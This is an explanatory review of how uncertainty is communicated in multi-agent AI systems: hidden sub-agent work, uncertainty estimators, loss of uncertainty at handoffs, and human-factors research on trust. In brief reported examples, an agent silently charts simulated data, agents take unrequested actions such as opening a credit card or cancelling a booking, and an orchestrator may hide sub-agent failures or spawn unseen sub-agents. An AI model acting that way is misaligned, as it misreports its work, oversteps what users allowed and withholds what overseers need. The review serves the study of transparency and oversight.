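# Communicating uncertainty in multi-agent AI systems: how users judge which agent to trust when they cannot see what the agents do

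## What is hidden from the user of a multi-agent system, and why does it matter?

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide one task among themselves and return one result. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking steps such as searching the web, running code or calling other software. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use several agents because the agents can work at the same time and each can have a narrower job.

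*From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems in which the user gives roles to several agents directly, systems in which users and agents work as peers, and hierarchical systems, in which one agent stands between the user and the rest. The paper concentrates on hierarchical systems, which many development tools offer as the default. The agent in between, called the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, and usually writes what the user reads. A handoff happens when one agent passes a result or a decision to another, which then builds on it.

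### A market report by four agents

Suppose a manager at a bicycle maker asks a multi-agent system for a report on the market for electric cargo bikes in her country. (The figures here are invented.) The orchestrator splits the job among a search agent, an analysis agent and a writing agent. The search agent finds two figures for last year's sales: 40,000 from a trade association, and 65,000 from a press release by a firm that sells market data. It passes on only the 65,000. The analysis agent compares this with 50,000 for the year before and calculates 30% growth. The writing agent produces four pages built around that growth, and the orchestrator adds a summary and returns the report.

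Had the search agent handed on the other figure, the same arithmetic would have given a fall of 20%. The analysis agent and the writing agent made no mistake, and a careful reading of the four pages would not turn one up. Several distinct things are missing from the manager's view:

1. Which agents took part. She may not know that a separate search agent existed, or how many there were.
2. What each agent did. She cannot see the queries, the pages opened, or the choice between two figures.
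3. What passed between them. The analysis agent received one number with no source attached, and she has no way to learn that.
4. How sure each agent was. "Sure" need not imply any inner life. It means an estimate, attached to a result, of the chance that the result is correct.

An interface can supply any of these without the others. A list of agents' names doesn't show what the agents did, and a log of every page the search agent opened can run to hundreds of lines without showing how uncertain the 65,000 figure was. An estimate of certainty may also be missing because no agent produced one, or because it was lost at a handoff.

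### What current products show

Developers hide some of the agents' work on purpose. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, advises users to delegate a side task when it would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The sub-agent works separately and returns a summary. In Anthropic's example, the user sees a row with the sub-agent's name, "code-improver", and a few words saying that its task is to suggest code improvements.

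The orchestrator may have little more information than the user does. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents explains that a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message goes back to the agent that called it. An orchestrator built this way would receive the trade association's figure of 40,000 only if the search agent included it in that message. So if the user asks the orchestrator "how sure are you about the sales figure?", it may give a fluent answer that is not based on any evidence.

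xAI withholds more by default. xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page last updated in November 2026, covers a service in which 4 or 16 agents research a question together and a "leader agent" (an orchestrator, in the terms used here) writes the answer. Only the leader's tool calls and final response come back. xAI encrypts the sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and leaves them out of the response altogether unless the developer asks for them; the stated purpose of including them is to carry the context into the next turn of a conversation. The customer does pay for all of it. Sub-agents' tokens and tool calls count towards the bill, and the response reports total usage, so a developer can learn that the agents made a great many searches without learning what any sub-agent searched for.

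OpenAI gives developers more information. In its multi-agent service, which is in beta with its GPT-6.2 models and others, every agent has a name that shows its place in the hierarchy. For example, a "reviewer" under the root agent may have a "tester" under it. Items in the output carry these names, but OpenAI's sample programs drop most of the material before it reaches the user. One sets three agents to review a code change for correctness, security and missing tests, with an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings, and returns only the root agent's final text. Another shows the user the root agent's words and sends the sub-agents' words to a log. A developer could easily display both, but the names only identify which agent wrote a piece of text and give no estimate of whether it is right. OpenAI also sets no fixed limit on the number of sub-agents in a run or the depth of the hierarchy,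 so a complete list of names could be long.

These descriptions concern tools for developers, and the same companies' consumer apps may show more or less. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has a more open design. The user can talk only to the orchestrator but, as Schömbs and colleagues describe it in the June 2025 preprint of their paper, also gets a step-by-step plan to edit and approve, and a live view of the sub-agent that browses the web.

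### Trust, reliance and confidence

Whether any of this matters depends on what the manager does with her report. Trust is her belief that an agent will do its part well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she accepts, checks or rejects the output. Trust and reliance often differ. She may doubt the 30% figure but still paste it into her slides because the meeting starts in ten minutes, or she may believe it but still check it because a new factory depends on it.

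Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and checking or rejecting it when it is wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research community around the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, says that designing for trust should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. An interface that persuades people to accept more output helps them only when that output is right. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025), a framework written mostly by staff of the network company Cisco, notes that researchers still disagree on how to separate trust, reliance and trustworthiness, and that "appropriate trust" remains contested.

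With one report from several agents, appropriate reliance has to work part by part. If the manager knew that the sales figure came from the search agent and that a rival figure existed, she could spend ten minutes on that number and accept the arithmetic. Without that knowledge she can take the whole report on faith, redo the whole of it, or throw it away, and redoing it defeats the purpose of delegating. (She might also judge all the agents as a single unit even if she could tell them apart, which is a matter for experiment.)

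A confidence score for each part would help if it were informative. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. But calibrated confidence doesn't always help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose the search agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it gives every answer 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If it instead gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right, it is still calibrated, but a user who checks only the 20 doubtful answers catches 16 of the 20 errors. Mirsky and colleagues, drawing on research on metacognition, make the same distinction between the confidence someone expresses and their ability to tell their correct judgments from their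 incorrect ones.

### Uncertain about what?

A percentage beside the growth figure could refer to several things, and the right response differs for each.

Uncertainty about facts is the familiar case: did dealers sell 40,000 bikes or 65,000? More searching might settle it.

Uncertainty about the user's meaning is different because searching cannot resolve it. The manager may use "market" to mean bikes sold or money spent. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors share. The agent can ask which one, which may try the user's patience, or pick the Peter Clark whom the user has cited before. An agent can misread a request and still get every individual fact right. In another of the paper's examples, an agent plans a business trip as a holiday and books a fine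 resort far from the meeting. In a hierarchical system, the orchestrator is the agent that reads the original request, so it is the one that faces the ambiguity. It picks an interpretation before the search agent gets a sub-task. If that interpretation is wrong, the search agent can be justifiably certain of its answer even though it was given the wrong question.

The consequences of an agent's actions can also be hidden from the user. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better price. Such effects are harder to foresee when several agents act at once. In a scenario from Scibelli and colleagues, a booking agent reserves a hotel, a budget agent cancels it and books a cheaper one, and a calendar agent arranges appointments around the first hotel, which is no longer booked. The user may watch all this happen, but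 gets no explanation and cannot undo it.

The remaining kind of hidden information concerns an agent's competence. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart features from a well-known dataset of leaves, it drew the chart from simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web, but it could not reach the internet from the command line where it ran its code. A user who knew that it could browse would have wrongly concluded that its code could reach the internet too. Users of a multi-agent system face the same problem with each sub-agent, since each may have different tools.

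More research helps when the facts are uncertain, and asking the user helps when it is unclear what they meant. If an action is risky, the agent can request approval, and if an agent's competence is in doubt, a record of its past performance helps. When a single figure combines all of these uncertainties, the manager can see how worried to be but has to guess what to do next.

### How researchers came to state the problem

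Bansal and colleagues, at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, published their list of twelve communication challenges in December 2024. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it caused, and whether it achieved the goal. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the user's preferences, and what to do differently next time. The other four apply throughout: helping the user verify behaviour, staying consistent, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to take into account. All twelve relate to "common ground", a term from the psychology of conversation for what two parties mutually know and assume.

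The list is based on its authors' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, not on a user study. It mentions several agents working together mainly as something that makes each challenge harder, but two of its cases are directly relevant to the cargo bikes. In the first, an agent compiles a 100-page survey of the literature. If the survey has no papers by a certain author, the reader would have to see the agent's actions to know whether it looked everywhere it should have, and the finished text does not include them. The second case counts against simply showing everything, so any proposal to put sub-agents' work on the screen has to address it. An agent that manages someone's social media sends so many updates that its owner misses the important one, about a post moved to a day on which it causes offence.

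Schömbs and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne, focus on multi-agent systems. They describe a user who no longer gives one assistant step-by-step instructions but acts as a "composer", setting goals and leaving the orchestrator to arrange the work. They derive six design challenges: opaque teamwork, parallel work, complexity that grows as the system runs, conflicts between agents, the user's understanding of the system, and trust. Their running example is a personal team of agents that sells goods on an online marketplace.

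They argue that an orchestrator spares the user the work of managing several agents, but also means that the user learns about those agents through the orchestrator. Trust in the whole system may then depend on how that one agent behaves and writes, and on what it chooses to mention. They ask what happens when a sub-agent fails and the orchestrator "abstracts, hides or ignores it", but leave the question open. Failures can also spread between agents. In the marketplace example, a pricing agent misreads a competitor's discount and cuts prices, a negotiation agent offers buyers even steeper discounts, and a sales agent advertises the mispriced goods. They also worry that agents may create further sub-agents that the user doesn't know about, which OpenAI's service now routinely allows.

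Schömbs and colleagues go furthest beyond the single-agent case in analyzing conflict between agents. For example, a sales agent instructed to sell fast proposes a large price cut, and a pricing agent instructed to protect the price structure rejects it. Both agents are working correctly but have competing goals, so the user's confidence in their skill is irrelevant to the dispute. Mirsky and colleagues note that older models of trust similarly distinguish a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate. If the orchestrator settles the dispute alone, the user sees one price and never learns that the agents disagreed. If the user always has the final say, the orchestrator saves little work. Schömbs and colleagues consider a mediator agent, preset limits on what the orchestrator may decide, and "roundtable" views that let the user watch agents weigh the options, but they test none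 of these.

The paper says little about uncertainty itself. It cites studies of confidence scores and uncertainty displays for single AI systems, and suggests that ways to signal disagreement or uncertainty within the group of agents could play a critical role in maintaining trust. It does not work out what such a signal would look like or who should produce it. The paper is conceptual, and its example of a user who stops trusting every agent after the pricing agent's mistake is illustrative, not drawn from data. It also notes that controlled user studies of multi-agent systems are still scarce.

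*CURE2026* (Gajcin, Jeromela et al., 2026), the summary of a March 2026 workshop on communicating uncertainty, states that agents make this communication even harder because users must deal with uncertainties across several agents without direct access to their actions and interactions. It cites Schömbs and colleagues for this claim, but Sarah Schömbs is an author of both papers, so they are not independent findings. "Without direct access" is also slightly overstated, since Magentic-UI gives users a live view of what the agents do, and OpenAI gives developers material they could pass on to users.

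Gajcin and colleagues add that the field has no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty of any kind. The workshop accepted four papers, on design teams who reflect together on a language model's output, visual cues in chatbot conversations that have gone wrong, philosophers' changing opinions of generative AI over three years, and how people and language models perceive uncertainty in social media debates. The last study uses many agents, but they simulate the people in a social network, and nobody in the study had to decide which agent's work to rely on.

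## What happens to uncertainty when one agent hands its work to another?

The manager can learn how reliable the 65,000 figure is only if someone measures the search agent's uncertainty and that measurement is passed on at every handoff until it reaches her screen. Most methods for measuring uncertainty come from research on a single model answering a single question.

### Ways to estimate an agent's uncertainty

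A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The estimate of uncertainty that takes the least computation averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer (usually their logarithms) and treats a low average as a sign of doubt. But these probabilities apply to wording, not meaning. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. An answer's total probability also falls as it gets longer, so a score can reflect length instead of doubt.

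Developers can also ask the agent how sure it is. This needs no access to token probabilities, and anyone can read the answer. Lin and colleagues call the evidence on language models' calibration mixed. Large models were nearly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, but training on human feedback can make the confidence they report less reliable and more inflated.

Another approach is to run the agent several times and see whether it gives the same answer. Semantic entropy measures this after grouping the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, then

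$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the developer runs the search agent ten times, and eight runs return 65,000 while two return 40,000. The entropy is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). An even split would give 0.69, and ten identical answers would give zero. The method requires ten searches instead of one. It also fails if the press release is the top search result every time, because all ten runs return 65,000 and the entropy is zero, whatever dealers actually sold.

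Using several models can help reveal uncertainty. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *COE* that existing methods mostly measure uncertainty within each model and miss disagreement between models. If one model always returns 65,000 and another always returns 40,000, each has an entropy of zero, and only comparing them exposes the conflict. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, though, because agents may share training histories and make the same mistake, as Lin and colleagues warn.

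A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers computed on the way to each token, to predict whether the model's answer is uncertain. Developers who use a model through a company's online service usually can't access these hidden states.

All of these measures can apply to a single step of an agent's work, but others cover the whole run. *TRACER*, for instance, checks an entire conversation for warning signs such as repetitive loops and illogical tool use. It gives the most weight to the worst episodes because an average could hide one disastrous step among many good ones.

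### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

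Suppose the search agent gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 24 are right. The 90% bin has a gap of 15 points and holds 60% of the answers, and the 60% bin has no gap, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The result depends partly on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores best.

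Confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, the search agent from the previous section that gave every answer 80% has an ECE of zero. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The agent that always states 80% has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The version that gave 95% to most answers and 20% to the doubtful ones also has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.875.

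Conversely, an agent that states 99% on every right answer and 97% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but a manager who sees "97%" will move on without checking. A developer can fix this by rescaling the numbers, because the right answers already get higher numbers than the wrong ones. Rescaling can't fix the agent that always states 80%, because its right and wrong answers get the same number.

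### From one answer to a whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the token probabilities from every step of an agent's run to estimate the chance that the run succeeded. They turn these probabilities into 48 features, such as how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level near the start and end, and the number of steps. A simple logistic regression, trained on runs that a language model labeled as successes or failures, converts the features into one probability. The language model's labels matched those of human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

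The table below shows results on three of the eight benchmarks. SimpleQA tests factual recall, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE (*Humanity's Last Exam*) has very hard questions from many fields. The middle column shows results from applying a standard correction, with one fitted constant, to token probabilities from the last step only. The last column shows results from the version of the method that keeps only the most useful features.

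| Benchmark | Stated confidence (ECE / AUROC) | Last step, corrected (ECE / AUROC) | Whole run (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The HLE row shows why both measures matter. The ECE falls from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC barely moves. A likely explanation is that the agents usually failed on HLE and the regression learned to give nearly every run a low probability. Those probabilities are accurate on average, and a user should prefer them to wrongly high ones, but they give little help in picking out the few runs that succeeded. On SimpleQA and GPQA, the simple correction achieves most of the whole-run method's reduction in ECE, and using the whole run mainly improves the ranking.

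These experiments used agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are now well over a year old. They also covered only the steps of a single agent, not handoffs between agents.

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it, and the stage of the agent's work at which the method applies. Almost none of the papers from before 2024 are about agents. The survey groups the methods into eight families and lists five sources of uncertainty. Two of the sources, ambiguous requests and gaps in a model's knowledge, also affect a chatbot that answers one question. Agents add unreliable tools, errors accumulated from earlier steps, and errors taken over from other agents.

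Their own experiments used four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. At checkpoints along each run, they compared the estimated chance of final success with how often such runs succeeded. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, when a user may be about to accept the result. An evaluator who reports one ECE for all stages would miss this overconfidence.

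### Three agents in a row

In the cargo bike example, suppose the developer tests each agent separately on the same 1,000 report requests and always gives it sound input. The search agent is right on 95% of them, the analysis agent on 90% and the writing agent on 98%. These figures are also invented. Assume that a report is right only if all three agents do their part correctly, that no agent repairs an earlier mistake, and that the orchestrator's summary adds no errors.

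If the agents' errors are independent, the share of correct reports is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 = 0.838$$

or 83.8%. Errors need not be independent, however. A request about a country with poor statistics may defeat both the search agent and the analysis agent. In the test, the search agent fails on 50 requests, the analysis agent on 100 and the writing agent on 20. If no two of these failures fall on the same request, they spoil 170 reports and 83% are right. If they overlap as much as possible, the other two agents fail only where the analysis agent fails anyway, so 100 reports are spoiled and 90% are right. Whatever the dependence, the figure lies between 83% and 90%.

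An interface that shows only the writing agent's 98% therefore overstates the report's reliability by about 14 points if errors are independent, and by at least 8 points in any case. The writing agent may be perfectly calibrated about its own job, turning accurate figures into accurate text, but the manager will read the 98% as confidence in the sales figures themselves.

The range is narrow here because there are only three agents and all of them are reliable. If each of twenty steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 36% if their errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 95% if they aren't. Lin and colleagues use a coin to prove that multiplying confidence scores can give the wrong answer even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time and each states a confidence of 50%. Multiplying gives 25%, but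 the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both succeed when the coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. In their experiments the errors of different steps were correlated, so a developer can't just multiply the steps' confidence scores and trust the result.

Real agents also retry failed searches and revise plans, so the assumption that mistakes are never corrected does not hold. For such systems, it is safer to compare the estimate with the outcome of the whole task.

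*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) separates each agent's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits. In its model, an agent's output is wrong if the agent fails or if at least one agent upstream has passed on an error. For the cargo bikes, this model gives the analysis agent's output a 14.5% chance of being wrong and the finished text a 16.2% chance, assuming that errors are independent and always pass downstream. The writing agent's own failures account for at most 2 percentage points. With that split, the manager would know to check the figures and leave the prose alone. The split depends on good estimates for every agent, and on those estimates reaching whoever calculates the combined risk.

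### Vanishing uncertainty

Uncertainty signals often don't reach the agent that receives the work. *Lost in Communication*, a paper on the website of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, uses the term "vanishing uncertainty" for the weakening of a signal between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it. In the experiment, a sub-agent replies to a question and an orchestrator relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators at both ends of the handoff, with three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The tasks covered knowledge stored in the model, estimates of magnitude, and tool use.

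The sub-agent's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the orchestrator's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so the questions where the sub-agent was most uncertain were not reliably those where the orchestrator was most uncertain.

Once "65,000" is in the orchestrator's input, the orchestrator only has to repeat it. It will give those tokens a high probability and produce the same number in run after run, so both token probabilities and semantic entropy will indicate confidence. The estimators are working as intended, since they measure a model's confidence in its own output, but the risk lies in another agent's output. A developer who attaches a standard estimator to the orchestrator and displays the result would be showing the manager how confidently the orchestrator copied the number.

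Perhaps the sub-agent could put its doubt into words, so that the orchestrator passes on "65,000, though another source gives 40,000". In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested how well such words survive. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's library renovation and marked 26 pieces of information, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. They gave the article to a model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the same model received that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 handoffs. They ran 100 such chains.

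On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 handoffs. Names and other anchors of the story lasted longest, while hedges and supporting details disappeared quickly. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost none of what was lost. In a separate study of texts that differed in certainty, the chains drifted towards the same moderate confidence. Tentative claims became firmer and emphatic ones milder, so a reader at the end would have trouble telling them apart. Readers rated the transmitted texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but recalled fewer facts correctly from them.

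Products rarely pass a message through 100 agents, as the experiment did. Its instruction to share "the important parts" also makes the model more likely to cut details, whereas a developer can tell agents to keep sources and conflicting figures. The experiment tested only one model, which had no task to complete with the information. The results are evidence of what happens by default, which matters because many developers will not change the default.

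### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the format of a handoff removes information about uncertainty even before any agent summarizes its work. An agent that calls a search tool must supply a query, and it can't add that two other queries were nearly as good. They call the result confidence laundering. The next agent receives a fragile decision in a polished form, such as a well-formed query or a fluent answer, and treats it as more reliable than it is.

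In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. If it sends the most probable query, the search tool receives the same text in both cases. Any later estimate based only on that text must then also be the same, whatever method is used.

The conclusion follows from its premises, but they are strict, and a downstream agent often has more than the bare output. It may have the original question and the pages that the search returned, and it can run its own search. The analysis agent could find the trade association's 40,000 figure without learning that the search agent had seen it. Shi and colleagues accept that such re-estimation is useful and often necessary, but they object that it starts after the loss and can't fully recover the first agent's uncertainty.

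One proposed remedy is a "latent carrier", which sends some of the upstream model's internal state along with its output. The lightest version uses a probe to turn hidden states into a risk score. A fuller version converts the hidden states into a few vectors and adds them to the next model's input. The fullest version passes part of the internal state directly to the next model.

To test the idea, they gave 600 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, to a small model, Qwen-1.5B, with a web-search tool. The model answered each question 20 times. Where its answers scattered over many meanings, the researchers labelled the question as uncertain. A downstream predictor then had to recover that label from what the handoff contained:

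| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The ordering supports the claim that hidden states contain information that is missing from the answer alone. HotpotQA's easy, medium and hard labels didn't help, since the model was about equally unstable on all three.

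The accuracy figures are less impressive given the mix of questions. Under the paper's stricter definition, 79% of the 600 questions count as highly uncertain. If the predictors faced the same mix, one that called every question uncertain would have been as accurate as the description in words and more accurate than the single score. AUROC is the better measure here because it doesn't reward a predictor for giving every question the same answer.

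The case against single scores is also weaker than it appears from the table. The labels come from semantic entropy, which is a single number. If the handoff had included that number, the predictor could have recovered the labels almost perfectly, though computing it requires running the agent 20 times. The experiment therefore shows that one particular score detected uncertainty poorly, not that any score would. Shi and colleagues are still right that no single score can convey what kind of uncertainty the next agent faces.

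Much of the paper is explicitly a statement of position. The researchers tested whether a predictor can detect that the upstream model was unstable, and they report that downstream overconfidence fell in every model they tried when the handoff included an uncertainty signal. They only argue for the broader claims that laundering makes errors grow across a system and that an agent with a latent signal would choose the right remedy, such as asking the user or searching again. Instability is also different from error, since a model can scatter its answers and happen to submit the right one, or repeat a wrong one 20 times.

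Passing uncertainty between agents is worthwhile only if the probabilities they share are roughly right. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* compares agents that share their probabilities with agents that share only their chosen actions. In a simplified setting and in a maze that the agents solve together, sharing probabilities led to better decisions when the probabilities were calibrated. When they were biased, the advantage could disappear, though correcting them afterwards helped.

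### Could a person read the signal?

The manager can't interpret a vector of hidden states. Shi and colleagues concede that this way of passing on uncertainty is harder to interpret than a score or a sentence, and they recommend adding a readable summary where a human needs to inspect it. The method may also fail between incompatible models, and many systems mix models from different companies.

Part of the signal could reach her all the same. A classifier that separates stable from unstable answers produces a number, and an interface can display a number. What she would lose is the reason. "High risk" next to the sales figure tells her to check it, but doesn't mention that a trade association published a rival figure. A description in words can mention it, and in the experiment the description was the best of the readable options. It was also clearly worse than the hidden states at indicating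 how unstable the answer was. So the most informative signal for another model and the most informative one for a person may be different things, and nobody in these studies tested any of them on people. (How people interpret a displayed percentage is a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

A more modest option is to pass on the evidence. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents send the orchestrator a message with three parts. "State" summarizes progress, uncertainty and obstacles, "request" proposes a change of direction, and "evidence" contains the supporting results from tools. When the researchers removed one part at a time on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, success fell in every case, and most without the evidence. The orchestrator apparently needed the tool results to judge whether the sub-agent's report was reliable. These results average only two runs per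 version, and a model, not a person, read the messages. But the manager could also read a search result showing 40,000, unlike a vector.

### Steering the orchestrator by uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can also be useful when users never see it, if the orchestrator acts on it before the answer goes out. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a system called HASSUM that does this. HASSUM extends HASHIRU, in which a "CEO" agent (the orchestrator) assigns work to sub-agents.

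For each sub-agent's response, HASSUM draws four more samples and calculates two scores, semantic entropy and semantic density. Semantic density measures how tightly the answers cluster when each is placed as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The orchestrator accepts a response if its density is at least 0.8 and its entropy at most 1.1. Otherwise it typically rephrases the request, tries a different sub-agent or consults several at once, up to a fixed number of rounds. The entropy limit is lenient, since five answers that split two, two and one among three meanings have an entropy of about 1.05, which is within it.

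The results vary a great deal with the type of task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without uncertainty scores | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with implicit steps | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
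| MMLU-Pro Law | Legal knowledge | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Combining several facts | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 68% | 54% |

Knowlton and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of error. Asking again often helped when sub-agents gave vague or wavering answers. On questions that combine several facts, the orchestrator still noticed instability and asked again, but it corrected few errors and turned many right answers into wrong ones. The questions on which Shi and colleagues could detect instability so well also came from HotpotQA. The two experiments used different models and set-ups, but together they suggest that detecting uncertainty isn't enough to determine how to respond to it. The researchers ran most configurations only once, on 100 to 500 questions each, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

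One question asked how much the television judge Judith Sheindlin had in common with the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. A sub-agent wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder. In a test that used entropy alone, the samples agreed well enough to pass, and the orchestrator based its answer on the wrong founder. In a test that used density alone, the first response scored 0.65 and triggered a second attempt, which scored 0.803. This was just above the threshold, so the orchestrator accepted the response even though it contained the same mistake. Using either score alone gave worse results on StrategyQA than using neither.

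The cargo-bike report has the same kind of error. If the search agent finds the press release every time, all its samples give 65,000, and HASSUM's orchestrator would accept the figure at once. Better models may make such errors harder to catch by sampling. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small sub-agents with GPT-5.4, average entropy on StrategyQA fell from 0.949 to 0.058, so the samples almost always agreed. Accuracy stayed the same, and more than a fifth of the system's answers were still wrong.

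## Do people trust each agent separately or the system as a whole?

When the manager gets no usable estimate of uncertainty, she has to judge the agents by her experience with them. Suppose she learns that the 65,000 figure was wrong and that the search agent chose it. She may lose trust in only the search agent, or she may also begin to doubt the analysis agent's arithmetic and the writing agent's prose, although both did their jobs correctly.

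Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined situations like this since the early 1990s. In their studies, participants supervised gauges, drones or household lights, each with its own automated aid. Trust is component-specific when people judge each aid by its own performance. It is system-wide when they judge the aids as one unit, so one aid's failure lowers their trust in all of them. Spillover is a change in trust in one aid caused by another aid's performance.

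When one of several aids becomes unreliable, both hypotheses predict that trust in that aid will fall. Component-specific trust predicts no change for the other aids, and system-wide trust predicts that they will lose trust too. System-wide trust also implies that people will rate the faulty aid too highly, because the good aids raise the average. A simple formula (an illustration, not one the experimenters use) shows both effects. Let $r_i$ be the true reliability of aid $i$, $\bar{r}$ the average over all the aids, and $w$ the weight that a person gives to the average:

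$$\text{perceived reliability}_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar{r}$$

Trust is component-specific when $w = 0$ and fully system-wide when $w = 1$. If one aid is right 100% of the time and another 70%, a person with $w = 1$ sees both as 85% reliable, the average of the two. This is 15 points too low for the better aid and 15 points too high for the worse one. A person with $w = 0.5$ sees them as 92.5% and 77.5% reliable, so she can tell which aid is better but still misjudges both.

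Under the formula, one poor aid also matters less when there are more aids. With one aid at 70% and seven at 100%, the average is 96.25%, so even someone who judges all eight as a single system should lower their rating of the good ones by less than 4 points.

### Gauges

The earliest evidence favoured component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. Participants could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. Participants' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

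From 2009 on, most results instead suggested that people judge the system as a whole. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying the drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The data suggested that participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability rather than assessing each aid independently.

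*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), a journal article on the same question, became the standard reference. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in the 2009 study were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and that participants could follow or ignore them. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one beside it. But the sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system. The flying task may also have mattered, since someone who is busy steering has less attention for tracking each aid separately.

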